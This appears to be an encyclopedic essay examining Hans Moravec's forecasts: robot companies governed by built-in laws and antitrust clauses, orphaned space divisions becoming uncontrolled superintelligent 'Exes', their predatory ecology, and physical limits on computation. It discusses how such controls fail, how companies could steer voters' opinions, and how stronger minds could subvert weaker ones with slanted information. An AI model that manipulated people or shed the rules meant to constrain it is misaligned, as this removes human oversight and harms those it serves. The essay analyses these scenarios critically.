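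The police clauses protect people from a single company that goes wrong through accident or malice, because the others remain sound. But if every company has the same laws, a drafting mistake affects all of them, including those meant to act as police. Splitting large companies into smaller ones does not help, because each part keeps the mistake.

Moravec pointed out a further danger. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing products for increasingly jaded customers. To sell these products, they would build ever more accurate models of human psychology. Even if every company obeyed the law and worked as intended, the "superintelligences, just doing their job", would understand people's minds well enough to steer them, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

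Moravec discussed manipulation as something companies do to shoppers, but those shoppers also vote. The plan relies on people to set taxes and revise the inbuilt law, and taxes would be a company's largest expense. A company that can steer its customers' tastes can probably also steer their opinions about tax, and it would gain a great deal by doing so. A clause against political persuasion might help, though someone would have to define how it differs from advertising. Moravec dropped the passage about manipulation from the 1994 and 1995 versions, along with the warning about tribes that tax too heavily. He shortened much else in those versions, so he may have just wanted to save space.

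### The escape clause

The laws built into companies would not restrain people who want to become more than human. A person who replaced their brain and body piece by piece with superior machinery could become as powerful as a company, but would have no built-in laws. Moravec considered an outright ban and rejected it because some people would transform themselves in secret, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. But with no restrictions, transformed people might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

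His compromise allowed people on Earth to improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further, or to become a robot, would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including police protection, their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space, "without further help or hindrance from home", and enough money to set up a comfortable homestead there.

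| | Human on Earth | Automated company on Earth | Former human in space | Orphaned company division in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No | Given up | No |
| Income | Pension from company taxes | Sales, mostly to people | One severance payment | Whatever it can produce |
| Law | Human law | Inbuilt corporate law | None | Inbuilt law that fades |
| Growth | Within broad human bounds | Limited by taxes and antitrust clauses | Unlimited | Unlimited |

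The severance payment gives people who want growth and don't mind leaving Earth a reason to go openly, but someone who wants unlimited powers and also wants to stay still has a reason to cheat. Moravec relied on the robot detectives and guards to protect everyone else from such people.

He suggested that voters might also permit "a small hedging of bets", in which the government would pay for a bolder copy of a person to emigrate while another copy stayed behind with its psychology altered to prefer staying. If pattern identity is true, the same person both leaves and remains, at least at first. The alteration is troubling, since the person who asked for the copies wanted to go, and the one left on Earth is content only because somebody removed that wish.

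Dewdney noticed that Moravec was more bureaucratic here than in *Mind Children*, and at times authoritarian. But Dewdney decided that his own worries were premature, because all the regulation served to get superintelligences off the Earth and into space, where they could develop freely.

### How a bankruptcy makes an Ex

Companies would also have reasons to go into space. Voters would put high taxes on large or dangerous facilities on Earth, but Earth's demanding customers would force companies to do enormous amounts of research. In space a company could build large structures, use great energies and isolate dangerous organisms cheaply. It would send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid to grow there, like the self-multiplying factories in Moravec's 1978 essay. He thought the Moon might be off limits, especially to companies that would change how it looks, but the solar system has thousands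 of other bodies. Once the facility was running, it might exchange only messages with its parent company, sending product designs to Earth and receiving reports on how they sold.

Such a division is tame as long as its parent survives, because it depends on Earth for its market and Earth's voters can reach it through the parent. If the parent fails, nobody on Earth sends the division instructions or market reports any more, but it still has its power supply, raw materials and superhuman mind. It no longer pays taxes or sells to people, so its inbuilt laws, such as a rule against cheating customers, hardly ever apply. It also redesigns itself repeatedly, and voters have no say in which of the old rules it keeps. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

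Exes that were once human are free of mandatory law from the day they leave Earth, while the laws built into former company divisions fade gradually. Moravec expected the two kinds to become harder to tell apart as they traded designs and rebuilt themselves, in an economy of their own beyond Earth's reach.

Several readers of *Robot* took "Exes" to mean only former humans. Taylor (1998), writing for *Booklist*, explained the word as "ex-humans", and Tom Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, called Exes robots animated by transferred human minds. Easton also expected robot servants to give rise to independent machines, some of them predators, but he didn't call those machines Exes. Blair had earlier described Exes as post-biological humans after reading Moravec's draft. The publisher's description of *Robot* may have encouraged this reading, since it mentions descendants who become "ex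 humans" by uploading themselves but not the orphaned companies. Dewdney correctly included both the former humans and the companies.

The difference affects how much control humanity would have over what happens in space. If Exes were only former humans, each would exist because a person had chosen to go, and a society could stop producing them by repealing the escape clause. But company divisions become Exes without anyone choosing it, so each bankruptcy of a firm with a research base in space could release another, even if every human stayed on Earth.

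The safeguards on Earth make such bankruptcies more likely. Antitrust clauses keep many companies in competition, which bankrupts some of them. Voters can also punish a bad company by dissolving it, but this would cut off its space division just when voters had most reason to distrust it.

Moravec did not explain why nobody would take over the division. When a company fails today, its creditors usually sell whatever is valuable, and a working research base on an asteroid would be very valuable. A rival could buy the base and connect it to its own market. Lawmakers could also add a clause requiring an orphaned division to accept a new owner or shut itself down. Either remedy would have to work every time, over decades and across great distances, because a single free division could seed new colonies. Even so, these remedies would make orphans much rarer than his account suggests, so he could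 no longer assume that ordinary business failure would fill space with Exes.

### How long it could hold

Platt pressed Moravec on whether robot companies would exploit loopholes and cheat on their taxes. Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt replied that these were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still looked fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything depended on how people created it. He called designing the machines and their laws the most important thing humanity would ever do, and he expected it to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

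Moravec thought the arrangement could last for some time anyway. The companies would want to obey, so people would not have to overpower them. If one went wrong, humans could not match its intelligence, but the other companies could. Companies would depend on human customers for nearly all their income. In his view, prosperity would remove most of the causes of human violence, and robot guards would deal with the rest. Taxes and the escape clause would move the most dangerous activities off the planet. Space divisions whose parent companies still existed would remain loyal to Earth, so the Exes would not have the solar system to themselves.

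Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy" because it would be less restricted and more competitive. If Earth's machines doubled in ability every two years and the Exes doubled every year, then after twenty years Earth's machines would have improved about a thousandfold and the Exes about a millionfold. Earth's defences would then be a thousand times weaker than the Exes they had to stop, even if both sides had started equal and every clause in every company worked perfectly. By 1995 Moravec was calling Earth's defenders "conservative, somewhat backward", and he expected them to lose in the end.

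Voters could try to close the gap by letting Earth's companies grow faster, but those companies are safe to live with because their growth is limited. The antitrust clauses keep each company small enough for the others to restrain. Defending against Exes would require the largest minds Earth could build, and no other company could restrain those.

Moravec accepted that the arrangement would be temporary. His synopsis of *Robot* compares tame machines to grown children who agree to look after elderly parents. With advance planning and "diligent maintenance", people could induce them to protect and support humanity "for a while", but the future belonged to the wild intelligences. In reviews of the book, Kirkus Reviews (1998) described "a long and graceful era of retirement" before the machines replaced people entirely, and Easton wrote that the idle life would not last. The 1993 essay dates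 the retirement economy to around 2050 and the growth of the Exes to 2100 and beyond.

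## How Exes were expected to live together

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec explained how Exes would originate, as emigrants and orphaned company divisions, and then described the society they would form in space. He warned that he found this society hard to imagine and could offer only "crude hints".

Moravec expected Exes to specialise, as living things do. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for the nearby stars. They would barter inventions, skills and even whole personalities over a communications network. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes split or send out seed colonies. Parts of a large Ex might evolve into parasites, much like the wild programs in *Mind Children*. He compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures could be as big as planets and would redesign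 themselves.

Moravec thought that Exes would use their superintelligent foresight to settle most conflicts by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. But an Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and its space, matter, energy and useful thoughts would be put to other uses. He suggested that humans who stayed on Earth too long before leaving might routinely be eaten too. A few might escape, like newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under hungry birds.

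The same ecology appears in chapter 5 of *Robot*. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, posted extracts from it to a mailing list because another member, Samantha Atkins, doubted that Moravec had described Exes lying in wait for newcomers from Earth. Atkins (2001) replied under the same title that the extracts contained no such ambush and left room for agreements and contracts. She thought the situation resembled many periods of human history, when people often took others' assets but usually didn't kill them. She was right about the ambush, but her comparison overlooks that someone absorbed by a stronger neighbour loses body and mind as well as assets, and so can't start again as a dispossessed person can.

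### Redesign instead of reproduction

Exes would change mainly by rebuilding themselves, and much less by having offspring. Evolution moves in small blind steps, so no animal species could suddenly switch to iron bones, but a designer can make that kind of change. Moravec's examples were radios, which changed from vacuum tubes to transistors but kept the same circuit design, and bridges, which changed from stone to iron but kept the arch. An Ex could likewise replace everything it was made of and keep a plan that worked.

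An Ex could not be sure beforehand which plans would work. Moravec wrote that forethought reveals the future "only dimly", especially when the thing to predict is more complex than the thinker. Building a prototype helps, but it exposes only the problems that show up soon. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because an Ex's prospects depend heavily on its neighbours, which are growing too, and a thousand Exes together are more complex than any one of them.

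Moravec kept Darwinian selection as "the final arbiter". Exes that made one big mistake, or too many small ones, would perish. A "lucky few" whose choices happened to be mostly right would found later generations. But selection reliably favors good designs over lucky ones only across many trials. Bacteria get trillions, while a solar system full of planet-sized Exes that keep absorbing one another might get a few hundred. With so few trials, one accident could wipe out a sound design, and a poor one could last a very long time.

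### Constitutions

An Ex that rebuilds itself freely might throw away whatever had kept it alive. Moravec suggested that Exes might prevent this by dividing their minds into a detailed design, which they would change often, and a constitution of general principles, which they would rarely change. He compared these to a country's laws and its constitution, or to a person's general knowledge and fundamental beliefs. For example, an Ex could replace its body and rewrite its whole method of trading without altering a principle such as "keep agreements".

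Nobody can work out all the principles' effects, so an Ex has reason to leave them alone. If a rule has served an Ex well for ten thousand years and the Ex cannot fully reconstruct why, a clever argument for dropping it probably contains a mistake.

Constitutions would still change occasionally, whether by accident, after long study, or when one Ex copied part of another's. Exes with better constitutions would slowly become more numerous, and those with very bad ones would die out. Moravec called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

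It is not obvious that a set of rules can be both a product of selection and a moral code. Selection keeps whatever helps its carriers last and spread, whereas a moral code is supposed to forbid some things that would help, so the two agree only where acting morally also helps the carriers last and spread.

Moravec expected the laws built into former companies to fade in space, but he also wrote that these companies would probably keep much of them. Both can be true, because selection would preserve the laws for dealing with other Exes and let those that protect people decay. A former company relies on its contract laws whenever it trades with another Ex, so it would soon suffer if it dropped one. It rarely deals with humans, so it could drop a law on human rights without suffering for it.

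### Why cheating would not pay

Moravec expected Exes to benefit from treating each other decently because they would live long and forget little. "In the land of immortals," he wrote, "reputation is a ponderous force." A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could keep records on billions, as credit bureaus do. Trustworthy Exes would find partners for trade and joint ventures far more easily than cheats would.

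This builds on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Moravec had already applied to robots in *Mind Children*. The game's best-known results come from computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited people to submit strategies and played them against one another. Tit for tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) devotes a chapter to its success.

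A small example shows why repetition matters. Suppose two equally powerful Exes swap designs once a year, and an honest swap is worth 3 units of energy to each. An Ex that takes a good design and sends back a worthless one gains 5 units, but its partner never trades with it again. If there is always a 90 per cent chance that the two will be able to trade again the next year, honesty is worth:

3 + (3 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.9²) + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30

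Cheating is worth only 5. It becomes the better choice if the chance of another trade falls below 40 per cent, because cooperating is then worth less than 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5. Long lives help to keep that chance high.

Long memories encourage honesty even between Exes that will never meet again. Cheating a passing stranger gains an Ex 2 units more than an honest swap would. But a regular partner is worth 27 units from next year onward. If there is a one-in-ten chance that one such partner hears of the cheating and leaves, the Ex loses 2.7 units on average, more than it gained by cheating.

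A reputation is useful only if it describes something that stays the same, but Exes would constantly rebuild themselves. Constitutions would help here too, because a partner who couldn't predict an Ex's next design might still trust the principles behind it. An Ex would need some way to prove what its constitution contained, though, and Moravec did not suggest one.

An Ex could also attack its neighbour instead of cheating it. Moravec told Platt that war would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Suppose that each Ex's matter and ideas are worth 50 units to whoever holds them, that a fight costs the attacker 20, and that each side has an even chance of winning. The attacker can expect:

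(½ × 50) − (½ × 50) − 20 = −20

Trading peacefully is worth 30, so attacking an equal is a bad idea even if no other Ex is near. Attacking is a worse idea if a third Ex is near, because the fight weakens the winner.

### What the weak could expect

The result changes if the neighbour is a human who left Earth late, with little to sell and no means of defence:

| | Equal neighbour | Late-arriving human |
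|---|---|---|
| One year's trade | 3 | 0.01 |
| All future trade | 30 | 0.1 |
| Neighbour's matter and ideas | 50 | 5 |
| Attacker's chance of winning | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Cost of the fight | 20 | 0.1 |
| Expected result of attacking | −20 | 4.9 |

The stronger Ex now does better by attacking. Even a patient Ex would attack, since it would need almost five centuries of unbroken trade to gain what it can take at once. The third entity would not deter it either, because such an easy fight barely weakens the attacker and leaves no pieces for the third entity to consume.

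Reputation could still protect the human. If the stronger Ex has ten regular partners, each worth 27 units to it, a 2 per cent chance of losing each one is an expected loss of 5.4 units, which is more than it would gain from the attack. But a partner that left would also lose 27 units, so it would need a good reason to go. An attack on someone who could not hit back would be poor evidence that the stronger Ex would cheat or attack the partner.

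Partners might object out of prudence, since any of them could fall behind one day and a rule against eating those who do would protect them. However, the strongest Exes would need this protection least and have the most power to reject the rule, which could also easily cover former equals but leave out arrivals from Earth. Moravec evidently did not count on such a rule, since he thought late emigrants might routinely be eaten.

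Humans have a somewhat better chance of being spared if Exes prefer simple principles. "Keep faith with everyone" is easier for others to check than "keep faith with everyone who can retaliate". An Ex that wanted its equals to trust it might therefore adopt the broader principle and spare a few humans, at little loss to itself. This protection would be a by-product, and it would last only until Exes could verify the narrower rule just as easily.

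Emigrants could also try to protect themselves. Easton wrote in his review of *Robot* that predators would absorb anything that could not resist or elude them, and humans could hardly resist. To elude them, some emigrants in *Robot* spend their severance payment on a fast starship and leave in an unexpected direction, as "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". In the example above, this works if the chase would use more than the 5 units the human is worth.

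Moravec imagined that other humans would negotiate favourable terms with an established Ex before it absorbed them, like students meeting company recruiters, or like Faust taking bids for his soul. Competition among Exes might improve the terms, but the absorbed human could not enforce them, so someone else would have to. An Ex would have a reason to keep its word while other humans were watching and had yet to choose an Ex, just as a company treats this year's graduates well because next year's will ask about them. The last human to join an Ex would have no such protection. Having good ideas to offer would not help much either, because the Ex would get them anyway by absorbing the human. A human would be worth keeping separate only if they were likely to produce new ideas that the Ex could not produce after absorbing that human.

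People who never left Earth would be just as weak. Fehlinger also quoted a warning from *Robot* that something from the Ex ecology would sooner or later "come back to bite".

### Cheating that nobody notices

In "The Age of Mind", part of his 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec described how competition among Exes would change as space filled up. At the frontier, Exes would race one another for unclaimed matter. Behind the frontier, established neighbours would surround each Ex, which could gain territory only at their expense. An Ex that understood matter better than its neighbour might push into the neighbour's space by force, by threats or by "convincing promises about the benefits of merger". One that understood minds better might send gifts of useful information, subtly slanted to turn the recipient to the giver's purposes.

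These gifts are a serious problem for the argument from reputation, which depends on victims noticing that they have been cheated. In the trading example, the partner stopped trading after one worthless design. If it never found out, it would keep trading, and the cheat would collect 5 units every year instead of once. At the same 90 per cent chance of continuing, that comes to 50 units, against 30 for honesty. A memory with room for billions of records would not help, since no victim would report anything, and a thoroughly subverted Ex might even recommend the cheat to others.

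The danger is greatest between unequal minds, where the threat of retaliation is also weakest. Moravec concluded that, almost always, "the more powerful minds will have the advantage." He kept that sentence in a later version of the passage, in *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997), where he called the competitors robots instead of Exes. The later version goes from a single sentence about their ecology straight to the expansion and the battle of wits, omitting the passages on reputation and constitutions that had come between.

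Moravec had given Blair a gentler account of the same contest. He said that robots at the edge would be like frontiersmen, while those in the interior would be like white-collar workers and compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. But a weaker mind could not reliably tell whether an interesting idea from a stronger one was also meant to subvert it.

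## How matter becomes computation, and how much would fit

An Ex surrounded by neighbours can no longer grow by claiming raw matter. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) explained what it would do instead. He wrote the text for a talk to the American Library Association. It refers only to robots and programs because he didn't introduce the Exes until a year later.

As robots spread outward, the frontier becomes a smaller share of their territory. If the frontier is the outermost light year of a sphere, it makes up 27 per cent of the volume when the radius is 10 light years, and 0.3 per cent when the radius is 1,000. Nearly every robot then lives in the interior, where it can get ahead only by making better use of the matter it already has.

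In Moravec's forecast, matter is more useful to a competing robot as a processor than as a strut or a limb. Robots therefore turn their limbs and sense organs into computing elements, then shrink the elements to fit in more. They also look for shorter ways to do each computation, and every gain in intelligence speeds up the search. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec suggested that robots with exact knowledge of the rules of physics might build structures that are to ordinary particles as "knitted sweaters are to tangled balls of yarn". Physical work diminishes until "every smallest action is a meaningful computation" and the region has become cyberspace. Minds then move among the old bodies as software. Eventually a wave of conversion overtakes even the robots doing rough physical work at the region's edge. The reviewer of *Robot* for the magazine Lingua Franca found the same transformation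 in the finished book, and had "the gravest doubts" about the projections leading up to it.

Moravec moved too quickly from the claim that thinking is more valuable than labour to the claim that all matter will be used for thinking. A robot gains by converting its struts into processors only while an extra kilogram of processor is worth more to it than an extra kilogram of anything else. Power supplies, cooling, wiring and defences against neighbours that can still use force also have value, which rises as they become scarcer. Competition should therefore lead to a mixture of processors and other equipment. Moravec told Blair that the cyberspace would be so smart that it "won't need physical action at all", but he did not explain why intelligence could replace strength so completely.

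### A market in memory and time

Moravec expected that residents of the cyberspace would have to earn the necessities of life, memory and computing cycles, in something like a free market. Some would do the equivalent of construction, by converting raw matter or improving regions already in use. Others would sell engineering discoveries, or programs that a buyer could add to its own mind. Agents would find deals for clients and take a commission, and banks would lend computing space and time. Artists would sell their work at unstable prices, because its value would depend on the customers' quirks. A resident that could not cover its costs would shrink and disappear, or merge with another. He thought the nearest present-day parallel was the way corporations grow, break up and combine.

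In this economy, new wealth comes from converting matter or from using it better. Once a region has no raw matter left, its economy can grow only by using matter better, until it reaches whatever limit physics sets. Moravec knew of such a limit but thought it was extremely remote.

A human mind would do badly in this market. Moravec imagined people entering it gradually, first by wearing a harness that let them see and act through a distant robot, then by spending more and more of their lives in such links. As they aged, electronics would replace their senses and muscles, and finally their brains. He wrote that a person floating in a dark, silent tank of body-temperature water begins to hallucinate after twelve hours, so a transferred mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. A chess program needs neither, because it works directly on a compact description of the position,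 without modeling a physical board or pieces.

Moravec estimated that a human brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits to store, and allowed a thousand times as much for the body and its surroundings, which brings the total to about 10¹⁸. About 99.9 per cent of a simulated human's memory would therefore be used for the body and surroundings. The human would also be slow, and Moravec compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. Other programs might have to appear as animals or demons, and data as books or treasure chests, and the human's mind would then have to turn these pictures back into ideas.

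To cut costs, the human could drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and keep only the details that people notice. The world would still seem to have colours, smells and faces. This would not be enough to catch up with programs designed for the work, so the human would be tempted to buy replacements for the innermost processes of thought too. Moravec expected the result to be a clear and wide-ranging mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In 1992 he wrote that a few people might make a living from human-flavoured art, while more would feel "a great economic incentive" to change. By 1997 he was making the stronger claim that "most will be compelled to streamline their interface".

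Pattern identity gives as little comfort here as it did for the merging minds of his early essays, since every purchase changes the pattern.

### Counting cities

Moravec estimated how many people a converted universe could hold. He deliberately kept to ordinary physics, and assumed that 100 atoms would store one bit:

- One person with body and surroundings: 10¹⁵ × 10³ = 10¹⁸ bits
- A city of a million people: 10¹⁸ × 10⁶ = 10²⁴ bits
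- The solar system's memory: 10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 = 10⁵⁴ bits
- Cities in the solar system: 10⁵⁴ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10³⁰
- Cities in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars: 10⁴¹
- Cities in 10¹¹ galaxies: 10⁵²

He gave the last figure as 10⁵¹, which is ten times too low. The copy of the essay on Carnegie Mellon's website has lost its superscripts and prints the number of atoms as "1056". *Hans Moravec's Speech*, a copy that Asbahr (1992) posted to Usenet, has its exponents intact and also gives 10⁵¹, so the mistake dates from 1992. The number of atoms is also about ten times too low, since the Sun alone has nearly 10⁵⁷. These errors hardly matter, because even if a brain took a million times more storage than he thought, one solar system would still hold 10²⁴ cities.

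By Moravec's estimate, everyone now alive would fit in 10²⁸ bits, which is one part in 10²⁶ of the solar system's memory. Humans would be hopeless competitors in the market for matter, but keeping them would take almost none of the available memory. A single resident with a slight interest in them could support them all, and a person who owned the necessary matter outright would owe no rent. If human minds disappeared from this economy, it would be because nobody cared to keep them or protect what they owned.

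### The Bekenstein bound

Moravec's upper limit came from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who had proposed it to stop black holes from violating the second law of thermodynamics. The *Bekenstein bound* limits the information in a sphere according to its radius and energy:

I ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

Here, I is the number of bits, R is the radius, E is the total energy including the energy of the mass (mc²), ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

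Moravec explained the idea by imagining an atom whose mass turns into many low-energy photons, each storing one bit. Lower-energy photons allow more bits from the same energy, but their wavelengths are longer, so they take up more room, take longer to read and tolerate less heat. A photon has to fit inside the sphere, so its wavelength can't be much larger than R, and its energy can't be much smaller than hc ÷ R, where h is 2πħ. Dividing E by that energy gives a number of photons proportional to R × E, as in the formula, though finding the exact multiplier takes more work.

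For an object at rest with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres, the formula becomes:

I ≤ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R

- Hydrogen atom: 2.6 × 10⁴³ × (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) × (5.3 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 2.3 million bits
- Human body, 70 kg, in a sphere of radius 0.9 metres: 2.6 × 10⁴³ × 70 × 0.9 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits

Moravec estimated in 1992 that a hydrogen atom could hold "about a megabyte", or eight million bits, and in 1997 that it could hold a million bits. The formula gives a result between the two. His 1997 figure of 10⁴⁵ bits for a human body matches the formula, as does his figure of 10⁷⁵ for the Earth. He also gave 10⁸⁶ for the solar system and 10¹²² for the visible universe.

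From the figure of 10⁴⁵ for the human body, Moravec concluded that the matter of one person could hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. The multiplication is correct (10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵), but the conclusion treats an upper limit as an achievable capacity. The limit per kilogram is also higher for larger objects, because the limit depends on radius as well as mass. The Earth's limit is about seven million times the combined limit for the same matter divided into separate human-sized lumps.

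Physicists have also debated what the bound limits. Bekenstein stated it for entropy, which measures how many different states a system could be in. His review, *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, treats a limit on entropy as equivalent to a limit on storage. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, called the general claim that the bound limits the information matter can carry "folklore rather than established fact". The version that Horacio Casini proved concerns how well an observer confined to a region can tell a state of matter there from empty space.

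Hayden and Wang tested the general reading on a channel in which Alice, who is at rest, sends particles to Bob, who is accelerating. Because he is accelerating, Bob can see only part of space and receives her signals against a background of heat radiation. Ordinary bits and qubits (the quantum version of bits) stayed within the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that lets a receiver test whether a message matches a given one, stayed within it only when the sender's space and energy were restricted as well as the receiver's. A computer that writes and reads its own memory is restricted in both ways, so Moravec could reasonably use the bound as an upper limit, though the result doesn't show that anything could get close to it.

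### The ultimate laptop

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how much a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop".

Energy limits a computer's speed. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ ÷ 2E to change into a clearly different state, such as a bit going from 0 to 1. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second. If all its mass is available as energy, E is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. More processors would not help, because each would get a smaller share of the energy and run more slowly.

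The number of states that the matter can take limits its memory. Lloyd estimated this by treating the kilogram as pure radiation filling the litre, and got 2 × 10³¹ bits. The Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume is about 75 billion times higher. If the density of Lloyd's laptop also applies to a human body, Moravec's quadrillion people still fit, but only at ordinary size:

| How the matter stores data | Bits in a 70 kg body | People it could store, with bodies and surroundings |
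|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms per bit (Moravec, 1992) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 70 million |
| One bit per atom | 7 × 10²⁷ | 7 billion |
| Radiation, as in Lloyd's laptop | 1.5 × 10³³ | 1.5 quadrillion |
| Bekenstein bound | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

Even Lloyd's figure is hard to take seriously as an engineering target. The memory would be at about a billion degrees, and he compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd and Ng (2004), in *Black Hole Computers*, pointed out that converting a kilogram of matter completely to energy would release as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. The explosion processes an immense amount of information, but nobody can program it or use the result.

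A black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly, but it would be a poor place to store minds. A kilogram of matter compressed into one has a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres, and because the bound depends on the radius, its memory falls to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, enough for about forty brains without bodies. Lloyd and Ng estimate that it would evaporate in 10⁻²¹ seconds.

Ordinary matter is more promising. Lloyd saw no physical reason why an atom could not store a bit, and quantum computers already stored bits on single atoms. At that density, a kilogram of ordinary matter could store about 10²⁵ bits, and natural forces between its particles could carry out about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Access would still be a problem, because reading and writing 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would take thousands of years.

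In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd also calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began. Moravec's cities of 1992 would need 10⁷⁶ bits, well within that limit. His 1997 figure of 10¹²² far exceeds it, which is another sign that the cautious estimate is more reliable.

### Stored minds and running minds

All of Moravec's city figures are for storage. If a city of a million people is stored on a disk, nobody in it thinks or feels anything until a computer runs it, which takes energy and gives off heat.

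The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature. At room temperature it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a civilisation that captured all its light could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A brain needs a hundred trillion instructions a second by Moravec's 1998 estimate, and a million brains need 10²⁰. If each instruction erases only one bit, sunlight could run:

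(1.3 × 10⁴⁷) ÷ 10²⁰ = 1.3 × 10²⁷ cities

That is about 1/750 of the number of cities Moravec estimated would fit in the solar system. Even this estimate is generous, because instructions on today's processors erase many bits and the calculation leaves out the simulated bodies and surroundings.

Almost all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so Moravec's estimate of 10³⁰ cities also assumes that they are built largely from the star that is supposed to power them. If the robots used only the planets, they would have about 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough for 10²⁸ cities, and sunlight could power about one in eight of them.

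A computer can do more with the same energy by running colder, as Dyson's slow thinkers would. But a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a computer at a tenth of the temperature needs 10,000 times the radiator area to shed the same power. Another way is to use a *reversible* computer, which avoids erasing anything because each of its steps can run backwards. In principle, it need not give off any heat.

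Errors make this harder, because the computer has to erase them. Lloyd calculated that the ultimate laptop would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, the one-kilogram computer would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to correct its errors, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

Heat also limits how large a computer can be. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, considers a solid sphere that cools only by radiating heat. Heat production grows with volume and cooling with surface area, so a bigger sphere runs hotter. At 3,600 kelvins, where the post assumes that molecular matter melts, a sphere producing as much heat per litre as a human brain could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres. A sphere of very efficient "quantum dot" circuits could reach 470 metres at full speed. Running the circuits at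 3 per cent of that speed cuts their heat a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger sphere does about 30 million times as much computing, despite its slower circuits.

Pumping coolant through the machine helps, but the pipes take up space. In the post's example of a sphere with a one-kilometre radius, pipes fill more than 99 per cent of the volume at full speed and 14 per cent at the slower speed. The post concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to be reversible or else be "mostly passive storage".

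Moravec wrote that every bit in a mature cyberspace would be taking part in a computation "or storing a useful datum". On these figures, most bits would be storing data, so most of the minds there would be waiting for their turn to run. In his market, memory and computing cycles are both sold as necessities, but cycles would be by far the scarcer.

### Why faster minds live farther apart

Residents who could afford plenty of cycles would notice something odd about space. When everything inside and outside a mind speeds up equally, life feels the same as before. But Moravec pointed out that light does not speed up, so a mind has time for more thoughts while it waits for a message. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. For someone thinking a million times faster than a human:

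1.3 seconds × 1,000,000 = 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

To a fast enough machine mind, the answer to a question sent to the Moon would seem to take a month to arrive. If a second felt like a year, as Moravec thought possible on very fast hardware, the wait would seem longer than two and a half years. Denser storage would make distances seem even longer by putting more and more information between any two points. Moravec compared this to the old steady-state theory of the universe, in which new hydrogen keeps appearing to fill the gaps as space expands.

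The delay also limits how large a fast mind can be. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and signals cross the brain in a tenth of a second or less, so distant parts of a brain can keep up with one another. A mind whose parts worked a million times faster would take 100 million steps a second. Light travels three metres in one such step, so the mind would have to be about that size to stay as closely connected. According to Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek made a similar argument. Light covers just over an inch between steps in a 10-gigahertz computer, so he expected advanced thinkers to keep their technology small. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* estimates that a planet-sized computer would take about 25 steps a second if all its parts had to stay synchronised.

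The planet-sized Exes that Moravec imagined would therefore have to think slowly or consist of many smaller minds. The post suggests a hierarchy in which small, fast units form larger, slower groups. That would fit Moravec's description of a cyberspace where the boundaries between individuals keep shifting, but it would make an Ex more like a large group of minds than a single one.

Delay also weakens his argument that Exes would be honest to protect their reputations. News of a cheat near Earth takes about forty minutes to reach Jupiter, which would feel like more than 75 years to minds running a million times faster than ours. Exes might live long enough to wait for the news, but a cheat could make a great many trades and redesign itself repeatedly before its distant partners heard.

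## What happens when the expanding region reaches Earth

Earth would have little warning, because a region of cyberspace growing at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the light that shows it coming. Moravec gave several accounts of what it would do to the humans who, in his forecast, live in retirement on Earth. The accounts differ on what takes the planet and whether anyone there survives.

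### How the reserve ends in each text

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec described the reserve as surviving, possibly protected by a planetary defence. He expected thought to eventually replace all coarse matter, which must include Earth, but he did not describe how Earth would be replaced.

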